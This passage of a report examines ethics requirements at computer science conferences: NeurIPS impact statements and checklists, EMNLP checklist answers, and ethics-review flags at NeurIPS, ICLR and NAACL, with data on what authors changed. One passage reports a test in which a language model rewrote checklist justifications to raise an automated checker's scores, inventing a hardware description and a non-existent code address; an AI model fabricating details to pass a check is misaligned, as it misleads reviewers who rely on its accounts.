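Hantke and colleagues, who interviewed 20 security researchers, also read 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences, the earliest from 1998. They found that guidance can take a long time to reach the people it concerns. The Menlo Report, the first attempt to set out ethical principles for research on computers and networks, came out in 2012, but none of the four conferences mentioned it in a call for papers until 2022. Some security researchers had helped create the report, yet for a decade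 few people outside a small group knew of it, much as few doctors had heard of the medical association's guidelines on executions.

The interviewees disagreed about what ethics rules are for. They named preventing harm to outsiders, building shared norms, teaching individual researchers and protecting the field's reputation, and some added protecting organisers from legal liability. Eighteen mentioned effects on the research community itself, such as greater awareness of ethics. The other two were concerned only with harm and liability, and thought conferences had already achieved their goals. How one judges a rule that produces hundreds of copied ethics sections therefore depends on the goal, since such a rule fails as education but might give organisers some legal cover.

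Only seven of the 20 interviewees had received any formal training in research ethics, including only two of the ten junior researchers. Conferences tended to leave this training to universities. Do and colleagues found a similar gap: several professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared their students, while students relied on their supervisors to spot problems. A newly appointed professor felt "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful" about such problems. In separate interviews, Sri Ramulu and colleagues had also found that security researchers relied on instinct and personal experience, and struggled to identify everyone their work could affect.

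Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate possible remedies from 1 to 5. Educational material on specific research methods scored 4.6 on average, as did adding outside ethics experts to the committees. Training for reviewers scored 4.1. A badge for papers with especially thorough ethical discussion scored only 2.45, mainly because interviewees thought ethics was too subjective for clear criteria. The researchers had told interviewees to ignore feasibility, which probably raised the scores. One junior researcher said they would not read educational material before writing an ethics section, and others expected reviewers who did not care about ethics to skip through any training.

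Several interviewees preferred examples of real studies to general principles. The computer scientists who spoke to Do and colleagues also wanted a collection of past mistakes so they could avoid repeating them. Neither study tested whether examples work, but the students who remembered Volkswagen give some reason to think they do. A conference could test this by randomly assigning authors to receive either a short case or its code of ethics, then comparing what the two groups did in their next projects.

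Some interviewees warned that too much regulation would lead more authors to have a language model write the ethics section. Several proposed checklist templates, like the one at NeurIPS, to add structure and reduce rejections over formalities. A template would make the requirement clearer, but a language model can fill in a checklist too, and Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance with surgical checklists without a measurable fall in deaths.

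## What authors wrote in impact statements and checklists

The computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed mostly considered possible harms when a form made them write about it. Much of what authors write on these forms is public, and researchers have read or counted thousands of these texts. Their studies describe in detail how authors changed their wording, but provide only limited evidence about whether anyone changed a project.

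### The requirement of 2020

In 2018 Brent Hecht and 11 co-authors proposed that authors discuss the good and bad consequences of their research in papers submitted for peer review. Two years later NeurIPS told everyone submitting a paper to describe its broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the conference's chairs argued that the field's growing influence obliged researchers to consider malicious uses and failures as well as benefits.

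The NeurIPS guidance on impact statements was short and easy to misread. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds, while the FAQ for authors ruled out rejection solely because of the statement. The two rules are compatible, since the first concerns the research and the second the statement. The FAQ also suggested a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." About 9% of submissions had no impact section, though NeurIPS required one in the final version of every accepted paper.

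In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper that year. Respondents tended to see the statement as a burden and were unsure how reviewers would assess it. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one.

The 2021 chairs reviewed the experiment using a survey of authors and a workshop on the subject. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, so they replaced the compulsory section with the checklist. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. The 2020 statement had not counted towards the page limit, but from 2021 any such discussion did. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to compensate, but authors could use it for more experiments instead.

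### Every statement from 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers published at the 2020 conference. They averaged 169 words, about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. The shortest consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

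To estimate how many authors had declined to discuss impacts, the researchers read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and assumed that every longer one was a genuine attempt. They counted 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. The share that avoided the subject is probably higher, because authors can also avoid it in longer statements.

Opt-out rates varied most by subject. About a quarter of papers in theory and in optimisation opted out, compared with 2% of those on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Rates varied less by employer, at 11% for papers by academics alone, 9% for collaborations between academics and companies, and 7% for papers by companies alone, although the last figure is based on only eight papers. Statements were longer when all the authors worked in the United States (182 words) than when all worked in China (135 words), perhaps partly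 because more authors in China were writing in a second language.

Among applied papers, impact statements averaged 166 words in computer vision and 223 in language processing, even without the GPT-3 paper. Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues traced computer vision research into surveillance patents, so authors in that field arguably had more to discuss than most. Across all the statements, the word "surveillance" appeared 79 times and "medical" 238 times.

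Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author who mentions a use in hospitals implies a benefit without using any of these words.

### What authors counted as an impact

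Nanayakkara and colleagues coded a random sample of 300 of the 2020 statements by theme. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), and privacy (19%). Only 10% mentioned the environment and 6% jobs.

Authors who cited efficiency, usually a technical merit, often did not explain who would gain from it. A statement that a method trains faster mostly repeats the paper's abstract. Some statements discussed only the contribution to the research field, and others described only benefits. Statements commonly listed benefits and ended with a brief warning. For example, one paper on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, noted that any such method might serve military purposes and added, "Our work is no exception."

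Some authors argued that their method only improved on existing ones and so gave nobody a new way to do harm. This may be true of each paper alone, but many small improvements can turn an unreliable face-recognition system into one that police can use. If every author makes the same argument, nobody accepts responsibility for the result.

The requirement made authors write things they would otherwise have left out. An earlier study by Birhane and others had found that influential machine learning papers very rarely discussed benefits or harms to society. In the 2020 sample, 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, and 21% suggested ways to use the work, or AI in general, more safely or effectively.

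### After the section became voluntary

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found that 768 (32.9%) discussed the topic. They read a dozen of the remaining papers in full and found no discussion that the search had missed.

A year earlier, about 90% of papers had made at least some attempt. Most authors stopped writing about impacts in their papers once doing so was optional, although they still had to answer the checklist. The page limit may explain part of the fall. USENIX made a similar change in July 2026, when it stopped requiring an ethics appendix. The fall suggests that requiring a section for one year does little to create a habit.

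The researchers then coded 231 of the 2021 statements for how authors treated responsibility for harm. In 33, authors described misuse by malicious people, often in the same few forms, such as faked videos. In 41, they warned about using the method for tasks or in settings it did not suit. These risks are real, but in both cases the authors placed the cause of harm outside the paper. In another 18, they denied any impact because the work was theoretical.

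Other authors told practitioners to take "care", attributed the risk to their whole subfield, or left it to future work. Liu and colleagues see this as disowning responsibility. The criticism is fair where the advice is vague, but leaving a risk to others can also be sensible. A hospital knows its patients better than the inventor of a general algorithm does, and it could use a specific warning, such as that the method fails when one group is rare in the data.

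In 26 of the 231 statements, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in five they had already carried one out. In one of the five, they had reduced the environmental impact of training a model by designing a faster algorithm. Speed is also a selling point, so they might have designed it anyway.

### Ethics statements in AI music research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compares a conference where ethics statements were optional with one where they were compulsory. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, offered authors an optional extra page for an ethics statement in 2024, and 37 of 133 papers used it. Six of these reported only that a review board had approved the study, and two more raised no ethical problem with the work. The remaining 29, or 22% of all papers, discussed a possible harm, most often copyright infringement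 (13 papers).

NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 papers on AI in 2024 and 2025 included one. Many were a single paragraph that closely followed the wording of the guidelines, and few discussed anything beyond funding and the recruitment of participants.

NeurIPS and NIME asked for different things, so comparing their statements doesn't show that requiring statements makes them empty. NIME's guidelines ask about funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, so authors who wrote about funding were answering the question. Authors tended to write what the instructions suggested, as they did when NeurIPS supplied a sentence for theoretical papers. A conference that wants authors to discuss copyright or surveillance would do better to ask about it directly.

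Barnett and colleagues also read 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the 25 had some form of ethics statement, and only two mentioned possible copyright infringement. One team trained its system on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs and included no statement. Another scraped about 50,000 songs from Spotify and used its statement to argue that this was legal. The difference from ISMIR suggests that authors are least open about a harm when admitting it could expose their employer to a lawsuit, though the sample is small and Barnett's team picked some of the papers themselves.

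### What a checklist entry looks like

Three recent answers to the NeurIPS checklist's question about whether a paper discusses its social impacts show how little the answer itself can mean.

- "Yes." In *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), a theoretical study of a technique behind many image generators, the authors explained that they had included an impact statement. They added that they had no societal or ethical concern, because the work is mostly theoretical.
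- "No." In *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026), about software that outlines objects in pictures, the authors explained that the paper addresses a technical problem and that any impacts are indirect and depend on how people deploy such software.
- "N/A." In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), about a setting that controls how random a language model's output is, the authors called the work foundational and saw no direct negative impact beyond those of the models they studied. They did mention a benefit, since a better setting can save computing power.

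None of the three teams saw significant harm in their work, but each gave a different answer. The instructions, as printed in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), add to the confusion by letting "N/A" mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. Counting "Yes" answers would mostly measure how authors read the question, rather than the field's sense of responsibility.

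### Careless answers

The largest recent measurement comes from language processing, where EMNLP, a leading conference, published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 checklists containing nearly 74,000 answers. Each checklist has five main questions and 18 sub-questions. Authors who answer "Yes" to a main question must explain any "No" to its sub-questions.

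In the conference's main track, 45% of the 2,074 required explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. Word count is a rough test, because ten words can be enough. Authors left the explanation empty most often when they had answered "No" to the question about potential risks (17% of the time).

Jinnath and Zhao also report that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work. The answer to the question about risks was "No" for only 223 of the 1,809 main-track papers, about 12%, so most of the 53% must have answered "N/A". That may be a reasonable answer for a study of, say, grammar in an extinct language.

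Contradictory answers are clearer evidence of carelessness. In 281 main-track papers, or 15.5%, authors answered "No" to a main question and then "Yes" to one that depended on it. For instance, some said they had used no datasets, code or models, then said they had documented them. The abstract gives only 6% and does not explain the difference. Even the lower figure means that many authors did not reread a form of two or three pages. A web form that greyed out the dependent questions after a "No" would prevent these errors, but it would not make authors think harder about risk.

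It is harder to measure whether the answers match the paper. Jinnath and Zhao found, but did not count, cases in which authors answered that they had discussed risks and pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters.

### Language models as checkers and authors

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 that let authors use GPT-4 to compare their checklist answers with their papers before submission. Authors volunteered 234 submissions, and the model found room for improvement in at least eight of the 15 answers in each. Authors complained that the model was inaccurate or too strict, so its findings don't measure how often checklists misdescribe papers. On the Code of Ethics question, its scores varied about as much between repeated runs on one paper as between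 different papers.

Of the 35 survey responses that described changes planned after the tool's advice, 14 mentioned better justifications on the checklist and six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Authors submitted a paper to the tool a second time in 40 cases. In three of these cases, they had changed the answer on societal impacts from "N/A" to "Yes". Across the resubmissions, more than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. In terms of the four levels of change, authors mostly improved the wording and sometimes the content.

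Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could cheat. They had a second model rewrite the justifications up to three times without changing the papers, and the scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The model invented a hardware description and a web address for code that did not exist. A conference that automated its checks would therefore reward authors for having a language model write their justifications.

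No study seems to have counted how many impact statements or checklist answers language models have drafted. Goldberg and colleagues cite an estimate that by January 2024 authors had used a model to substantially alter 17.5% of computer science abstracts. The share may well be higher for a compulsory section that few people enjoy writing, and it has probably risen since.

### Why the form invites box-ticking

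Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors had written their 2020 statements near the end of the project, based on how the statements described impacts. NeurIPS had announced the rule that year when many projects were already well advanced. Authors now know to expect the question and could think about it earlier, but the form has no question about when they did.

Authors also have little incentive to be candid. Admitting that police could use a method to follow protesters gives reviewers a reason to flag the paper, which an author can avoid by calling the work theoretical. *Institutionalizing Ethics in AI Through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) lists such pressures among the risks of the 2020 rule, along with the time a good statement takes. Funding agencies may have made the problem worse, because their impact sections encourage researchers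 to emphasise benefits, and some authors may have assumed NeurIPS wanted the same.

Jinnath and Zhao cite a study of an earlier reproducibility checklist, covering 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "Yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Some authors had given the same answer to every question. The higher acceptance rates may only mean that careful researchers write better papers, but an author who sees the pattern has a reason to tick "Yes".

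Finally, reviewers have little power to act on the statements they read. In 2020 they could not reject a paper for a poor statement. Today's ethics reviewers advise but do not decide, and the 2021 chairs of NeurIPS described ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive". Some statements may also have no attentive reader. *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of reviewers who use language models rose from about 19% in 2025 to more than half in 2026. If one model writes the statement and another reviews the paper, perhaps nobody has thought about the harm.

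### The case for making authors write

Some supporters of the impact statement requirement in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey found the thought process the most valuable part of writing a statement, and 16% of respondents had sought help from someone outside the project. In 2020, three quarters of theory papers discussed impacts to some degree, even though NeurIPS had told their authors that they need not. Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year with little guidance is too short a trial. They also argue that the statements show which harms researchers already recognise, such as bias and privacy, and so which ones they neglect.

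The GPT-3 paper is the best example in defence of the NeurIPS rule requiring impact statements. Some of its authors contributed mainly by analysing fairness, threats and other ethical issues, which goes well beyond adding a paragraph. But OpenAI planned to offer the model to customers and had its own reasons to study misuse, so the rule may not have caused this work.

Writing a statement could plausibly prompt reflection, but an hour or two at the end of a project is little time for it. Reflection would matter most if it influenced the next project. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested interviewing researchers about whether writing a statement had changed their later choices. The interviews by Do and colleagues come closest to such a study, and they give little sign that it had.

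### What the texts leave out

Researchers who code these statements cannot tell whether an author spent a week or two minutes on one. "Not applicable" may be an honest answer for a proof that an algorithm converges, and 200 fluent words about fairness may come from a previous paper. A team may also have used a safeguard, such as restricting access to its model, without mentioning it. Most of these studies cover only accepted papers, so they miss statements that accompanied rejected work.

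These studies also have not tested whether authors' predictions came true. The 2020 statements are now old enough for a partial test. Researchers could use the method that Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues applied to computer vision to find which 2020 NeurIPS papers have been cited in later surveillance patents, then check how many of those papers' authors had predicted this use in their impact statements. If few had, the conference would have reason to ask people who know the surveillance industry, as well as authors, what a method might be used for.

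## What ethics review changed in submitted papers

Authors judge the possible harms of their own work in an impact statement, whereas in ethics review someone else judges them before the conference decides whether to publish the paper. NeurIPS does not label the papers that go through ethics review, but its organisers have published totals for several years. At ICLR, where reviews are public, researchers have followed flagged papers after rejection to see what the authors changed.

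### From flag to decision

NeurIPS first tried ethics review in 2020, with one adviser and 22 ethics reviewers. They assessed only the 13 papers that had both strong technical reviews and an ethics flag. The chairs, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), said the conference rejected four of the papers for ethical reasons and accepted seven on conditions. Some authors had to rewrite their broader impact section, and others had to change the study itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset.

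In 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics review, even those with no chance of acceptance, so that all the authors could learn from it. A technical reviewer flagged a paper by ticking a box on the review form and chose the kind of expertise it needed. An algorithm then assigned the paper to two of the 105 ethics reviewers, who joined the technical reviewers' discussion and could exchange comments with the authors. If the ethics reviewers raised a serious problem, the ethics chairs and program chairs decided together.

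Technical reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions that year, by NeurIPS's count. The chairs accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared at the conference. They rejected one other paper on ethical grounds, because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. A separate track for datasets joined the process late. Reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and the track rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

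NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The flags may not have caused the lower rate, because some reviewers had flagged papers just for presenting their results badly.

ICLR sent fewer papers to its ethics experts in 2023. Five program chairs sorted 190 flagged papers and handled those that raised only policy questions or seemed to carry no immediate risk themselves. At least 20 papers went to the ethics committee for detailed discussion. The organisers gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and reviewed lower-scoring ones only if they were still in contention. ICLR accepted five papers conditionally. It accepted the rest without ethical conditions or rejected them for technical reasons. Limiting expert review saved effort, but a low-scoring paper might get no ethical advice beyond a technical reviewer's complaint.

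Language processing conferences have published more about what happened after ethics reviewers gave their opinion. In 2021 technical reviewers for NAACL, the North American conference, flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8%. Two smaller tracks added 13 more. The ethics chairs asked reviewers who had given no reason for a flag to supply one or withdraw it, which left 113 papers. Each went to two ethics reviewers from countries other than the authors', to protect the reviewers from reprisals. Of the 30 papers still likely to be accepted, the ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting four (NAACL, 2021).

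NAACL's program chairs imposed conditions on only seven papers. Six met them, and the conference rejected the seventh. Most of the conditions required authors to explain how they had treated participants, what a review board had approved, or whether their data collection complied with websites' terms of service. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) concludes that a conference committee sees a study too late to ensure ethical conduct. The chairs wanted universities' review boards and legal departments to do most of this work. Studies would then be reviewed earlier, but these boards generally do not consider a technology's effects on society.

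### How often reviewers flag papers

NeurIPS has published two different totals for papers flagged for ethics review in 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), written by that year's ethics chairs, reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, or 500 in all. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave the 2022 figures as 362 and 112, or 474 in all, 4.37% of submissions. Neither post explains the difference. The chairs may have counted on different dates, or only one count may include papers that the chairs themselves found.

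In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77%, a lower rate than in 2022. The ethics chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, especially in the datasets track, where the rate fell from 25% to 11%. But the review form had also changed. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without choosing an area of concern, and 80 flagged main-track papers had no area marked. In 2023 main-track reviewers had to choose at least one. Without those 80 papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. The fall in the datasets track could also reflect fewer mistaken flags, since Luccioni and colleagues had found no apparent issue in 50 of the 81 papers they counted there.

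The next year, reviewers flagged 958 papers, or 5.48%, according to NeurIPS (2024). This overall rate was higher than in any of the previous three years. The following year's fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025), lists 641 ethics reviewers, up from 377, but does not give the number of flagged papers.

Flagged submissions at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, according to a count of public reviews in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). The conference had also grown quickly, and the 2026 figure is about 5.6% of the 19,525 valid submissions that ICLR (2026) reported. Language models may account for some of the flags. ICLR ran two detectors on its 2026 reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both classified as entirely machine-written. *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (CSPaper, 2025), an attendee's account of the meeting, reports that models had written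 some ethics reviews too. If models flag papers more readily than people do, the rate could rise without any change in the research.

The table gathers the published figures. A dash marks a number that the organisers' reports and Nishi's study do not give.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 (main track) | 265 | 2.9% | 8 | 1 |
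| NAACL 2021 (main track) | 143 | 8.0% | 7 | at least 1 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% | – | – |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | – | 5 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | – | – |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 | 5.6% | – | – |

Where organisers reported outcomes, very few flags led to a condition or a rejection. At NeurIPS 2021, this happened to nine of the 265 flagged main-track papers. Any larger effect would have to come from advice that authors were free to ignore.

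### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, who analysed the 2021 impact statements, also read that year's 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding something in two thirds of the reviews, often a discussion of risks or more documentation, and removing something in only six. In about half, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem. In 27%, they asked for steps to reduce a problem, though a fuller discussion of possible safeguards could count as such a step.

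Some requests did concern the research itself. One reviewer wanted the authors to drop experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive. Another objected to Tiny Images, a dataset its creators had withdrawn the year before. The authors promised to replace it and said they had used it only because a paper at ICLR 2021 had. Replacing the dataset is a substantive change, and the authors' explanation shows how a withdrawn dataset can spread from one conference to the next.

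Other reviewers excused authors because the problem was common in the field. One argued that a single team should not have to answer for using two large image collections that were already well established. This is fair to the team, but if every reviewer took the same view, reviewers would never raise the problem with any paper.

Authors mostly responded politely, and in 56 cases they said they would adopt some or all of the suggestions. But as Liu and colleagues point out, NeurIPS checked the changes before publication only for conditionally accepted papers, so in the other cases nobody had to verify that the authors kept their promises.

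The public reviews probably give too favourable a picture because they leave out 215 rejected papers that went through ethics review. Authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews written that year, or 31%. An author whose paper is about to be rejected on technical grounds has little reason to discuss its ethics.

*2024Q3 Reports* (2024), from ACL, the main international conference on language processing, gives some evidence that a severe ethics review can affect where authors send a paper. Authors in the field can get reviews from a shared service before deciding whether to commit a paper to a conference. In 2024 ethics reviewers found major issues in 26 or 27 papers (the report gives both numbers), and authors committed seven of these to ACL, which accepted three after considering the authors' responses. Reviewers found minor issues in 24 papers, and authors committed 19. Some authors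 may have held a paper back to fix the ethical problem, and others because the technical reviews were poor. The report does not compare the papers' technical scores.

### Two committees, different flags

In 2021 the NeurIPS program chairs tested how much a paper's outcome depends on who reviews it. They chose 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees, without telling the committees about the second copy. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

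If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap of three was higher than that, but small compared with the 42 papers that either set of committees flagged. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it about 13% of the time.

Reviewers also disagree about scientific quality, but less. The committees made different acceptance decisions for 23.0% of the papers, about a third less than the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. They disagreed on ethics flags for 39 papers, only about a tenth fewer than the roughly 44 expected from random flagging. These numbers are small, and in another run the number of papers flagged by both committees might have been one or six, but even with six, most flags would have come from only one committee.

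Of the papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2021, 97% were flagged by only one reviewer. An author who resubmits a rejected paper unchanged to another conference therefore has a good chance of never hearing the objection again.

### Mistaken flags and missed papers

Ethics reviewers agreed with one another more than technical reviewers did about which papers to flag, and they rejected many of the flags. At NeurIPS in 2021, 202 papers received two ethics reviews, and at least one ethics reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61% of them. NeurIPS's breakdown of that group implies that neither reviewer saw an issue in about 35% of the 202 papers, only one did in about 26%, and both did in the remaining 39%. If the reviewers had answered at random but found issues at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about half the papers.

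The ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether authors had already dealt with the issue. In 82% of the papers with two reviews, at least one reviewer thought the authors had not acknowledged it, and in 43% of those cases the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately. Authors who received such conflicting reviews could reasonably conclude that they had done enough.

The form caused several mistaken flags. NeurIPS had listed plagiarism among the ethical issues, although it was a matter for the program chairs. ICML now sends flags for plagiarism, fraud and collusion straight to its program chairs. The 2022 NeurIPS form let technical reviewers choose a category for a flag but gave them no room to explain it. The ethics chairs had to read 115 flagged main-track papers that lacked even a category, and found no apparent issue in 103. They relayed a suggestion to make a written explanation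 compulsory. ICML's 2026 form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, has an optional box for an explanation.

Papers that ethics review missed are harder to count. Late in the 2021 review period, the NeurIPS program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found papers that should have been flagged, and recommended that future chairs run such a search systematically. The 2022 chairs also used keywords to find papers on surveillance, facial recognition and biometric data.

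A keyword search applies the same test to every paper, and it works well for a dataset with a distinctive name. It is less reliable for surveillance, because a paper on tracking people may call them "objects" and never use the word "surveillance". Keyword searches also miss problems that the organisers have not thought of.

The problems that ethics experts confirmed were often serious. In the 2022 datasets track, Luccioni and colleagues classed two of the 31 confirmed cases as minor, 25 as serious, and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track chairs made the final decisions, which the published account does not include.

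### Following rejected papers

Conferences usually attach no ethical condition to a paper flagged for ethics, and most flagged papers are rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues, at MIT and Harvard, studied what the authors did next. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with more than 185,000 public reviews. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of these submissions for ethics, all from 2022 onwards because the 2021 data did not include flags. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

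Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors before resubmitting it. The researchers therefore searched OpenAlex, a large open index of scholarly work, for variants of the titles, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstracts. They ranked the results by how closely they matched and kept 601 likely pairs. After reading each pair, they judged 446 to be resubmissions of the same project.

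For each of the 446 papers, the researchers found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a change as procedural if it concerned matters such as consent, access to data, release or oversight, and as methodological if it altered the data, models, evaluations or experimental design. They counted new text about limitations or harms as mainly rhetorical if the research itself stayed the same.

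- In 217 resubmissions (49%), the authors made no observable change related to the concern.
- In 153 (34%), they mainly changed how they described or discussed the work.
- In 76 (17%), they changed procedures or methods. Of these, 57 changed both, 14 mainly procedures and five mainly methods.

The 76 include authors who introduced consent or institutional board review, removed identifying information, restricted access to data, or added safety evaluations. The first two groups make up 83% of the resubmissions. Across the four levels of change, most authors who made any change revised the paper's wording or content.

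### Promises made in the discussion period

The researchers then read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. In eleven, ethics review appeared to have changed the research, and in eight it had not. In the other six, the authors were already following the relevant practice when the paper was flagged.

While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions. After rejection, they often dropped these concessions from the next version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to the original reviewers no longer having any say over the paper, while the next ones may not raise the point. This explanation is plausible, and the low overlap between committees at NeurIPS supports it. But Nishi and colleagues do not count how many authors dropped a concession, and some teams might have lost interest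 in the project or run out of time.

In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics scored the paper higher (6) than the others did (4 or 5). Authors revising for the next conference would naturally work on what the harsher reviewers disliked. Several authors also treated the ethical objection as a dispute over the conventions of their discipline rather than as a reason to change the study.

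The researchers invited every corresponding author from the 25 papers to an interview. The invitation was neutral and did not mention their hypothesis. Three accepted. The first said that the resubmission was mostly similar, with another table and more metrics, and that peer review served "mostly to filter out papers". Reviewers had repeated objections to text that the team had already revised.

The second accepted several criticisms as fair but thought the reviewers had fixated on one aspect of the project. The team cut that part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. This author described peer review as "an editorial process", although recruiting thousands more people considerably changed the study itself. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared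 review to a "coin flip".

### How far to trust the 17%

The study could underestimate the effect of flags, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers only projects that reappeared in public. Abandoning a harmful project after a flag would be the largest change, but such a project would not be among the 446. The search also ranked candidates partly by how similar the titles and abstracts were, so a thoroughly redesigned project would have been harder to find.

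The missing papers do not show that flags deterred anyone, however, because many rejected papers disappear whatever the reason for rejection. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680, or 54%. Nishi and colleagues traced 24% of theirs. The two rates are hard to compare because the earlier search took place about seven years after the rejections. Of the 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions, 1,100 came from the 2026 conference, and their authors had only months to publish a new version.

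The 2014 papers also suggest that authors change so little because they have little time to revise before resubmitting. AAAI, which published more of these papers than any other conference, had a submission deadline six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions. An author can rewrite a paragraph in six days but can hardly collect a dataset again with proper consent. Rejected papers could also still be influential, and the most cited one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

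The 17% could instead be too high, because there was no comparison group of unflagged papers. Authors often add experiments and evaluations between submissions, and some of the 76 might have made the same changes anyway. For a better test, researchers could use the public reviews to match each flagged paper with an unflagged one from the same year, on a similar topic and with similar scores. People who did not know which papers had been flagged could then judge how the methods changed. Four researchers did the original coding and met regularly to keep their judgments consistent, but they do not report how often two of them independently reached the same judgment.

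Some authors were also right to change nothing. If the rate at ICLR was similar to the 35% of NeurIPS papers in which neither ethics reviewer saw an issue, about 158 of the 446 ICLR flags may have been mistaken. Even if all 76 substantive changes came from the remaining 288 cases, they would make up only 26% of them. Rewording can also be the right response. A team that had obtained consent but forgotten to mention it needed only to add a sentence, and such cases exist, since six authors already followed the relevant practice.

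The study mainly tests the effect of a technical reviewer's flag. Many of the authors probably never heard from an ethics expert, because ICLR 2023 gave detailed ethics review to only some flagged papers and put those with low scores last. Expert advice might persuade more authors. During review for the 2026 conference, someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers, and ICLR froze the discussion and reset every score to its value before the authors had replied. What authors conceded there may therefore differ from what they would concede in a normal year.

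Three interviews are too few to show how common any attitude is among authors, and the people who agreed to talk may have been more interested in the subject than the 22 who did not. The classification of the 446 papers is much stronger evidence because it is based on what the authors published rather than what they remembered. It shows what happened to flagged projects, but not whether their authors chose a different kind of project next.

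## Which mechanisms machine learning conferences could adopt

Ethics flags rarely led ICLR authors to change their methods, partly because reviewers who raised a concern had no further say once the conference rejected the paper. The mechanisms that changed conduct in other fields relied on more lasting power over people and institutions. Psychologists at Guantánamo could lose their licences, and universities that ignored the review rules could lose federal money. A conference that wants to copy such a mechanism needs similar power, or a partner that has it.

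### Decoupling

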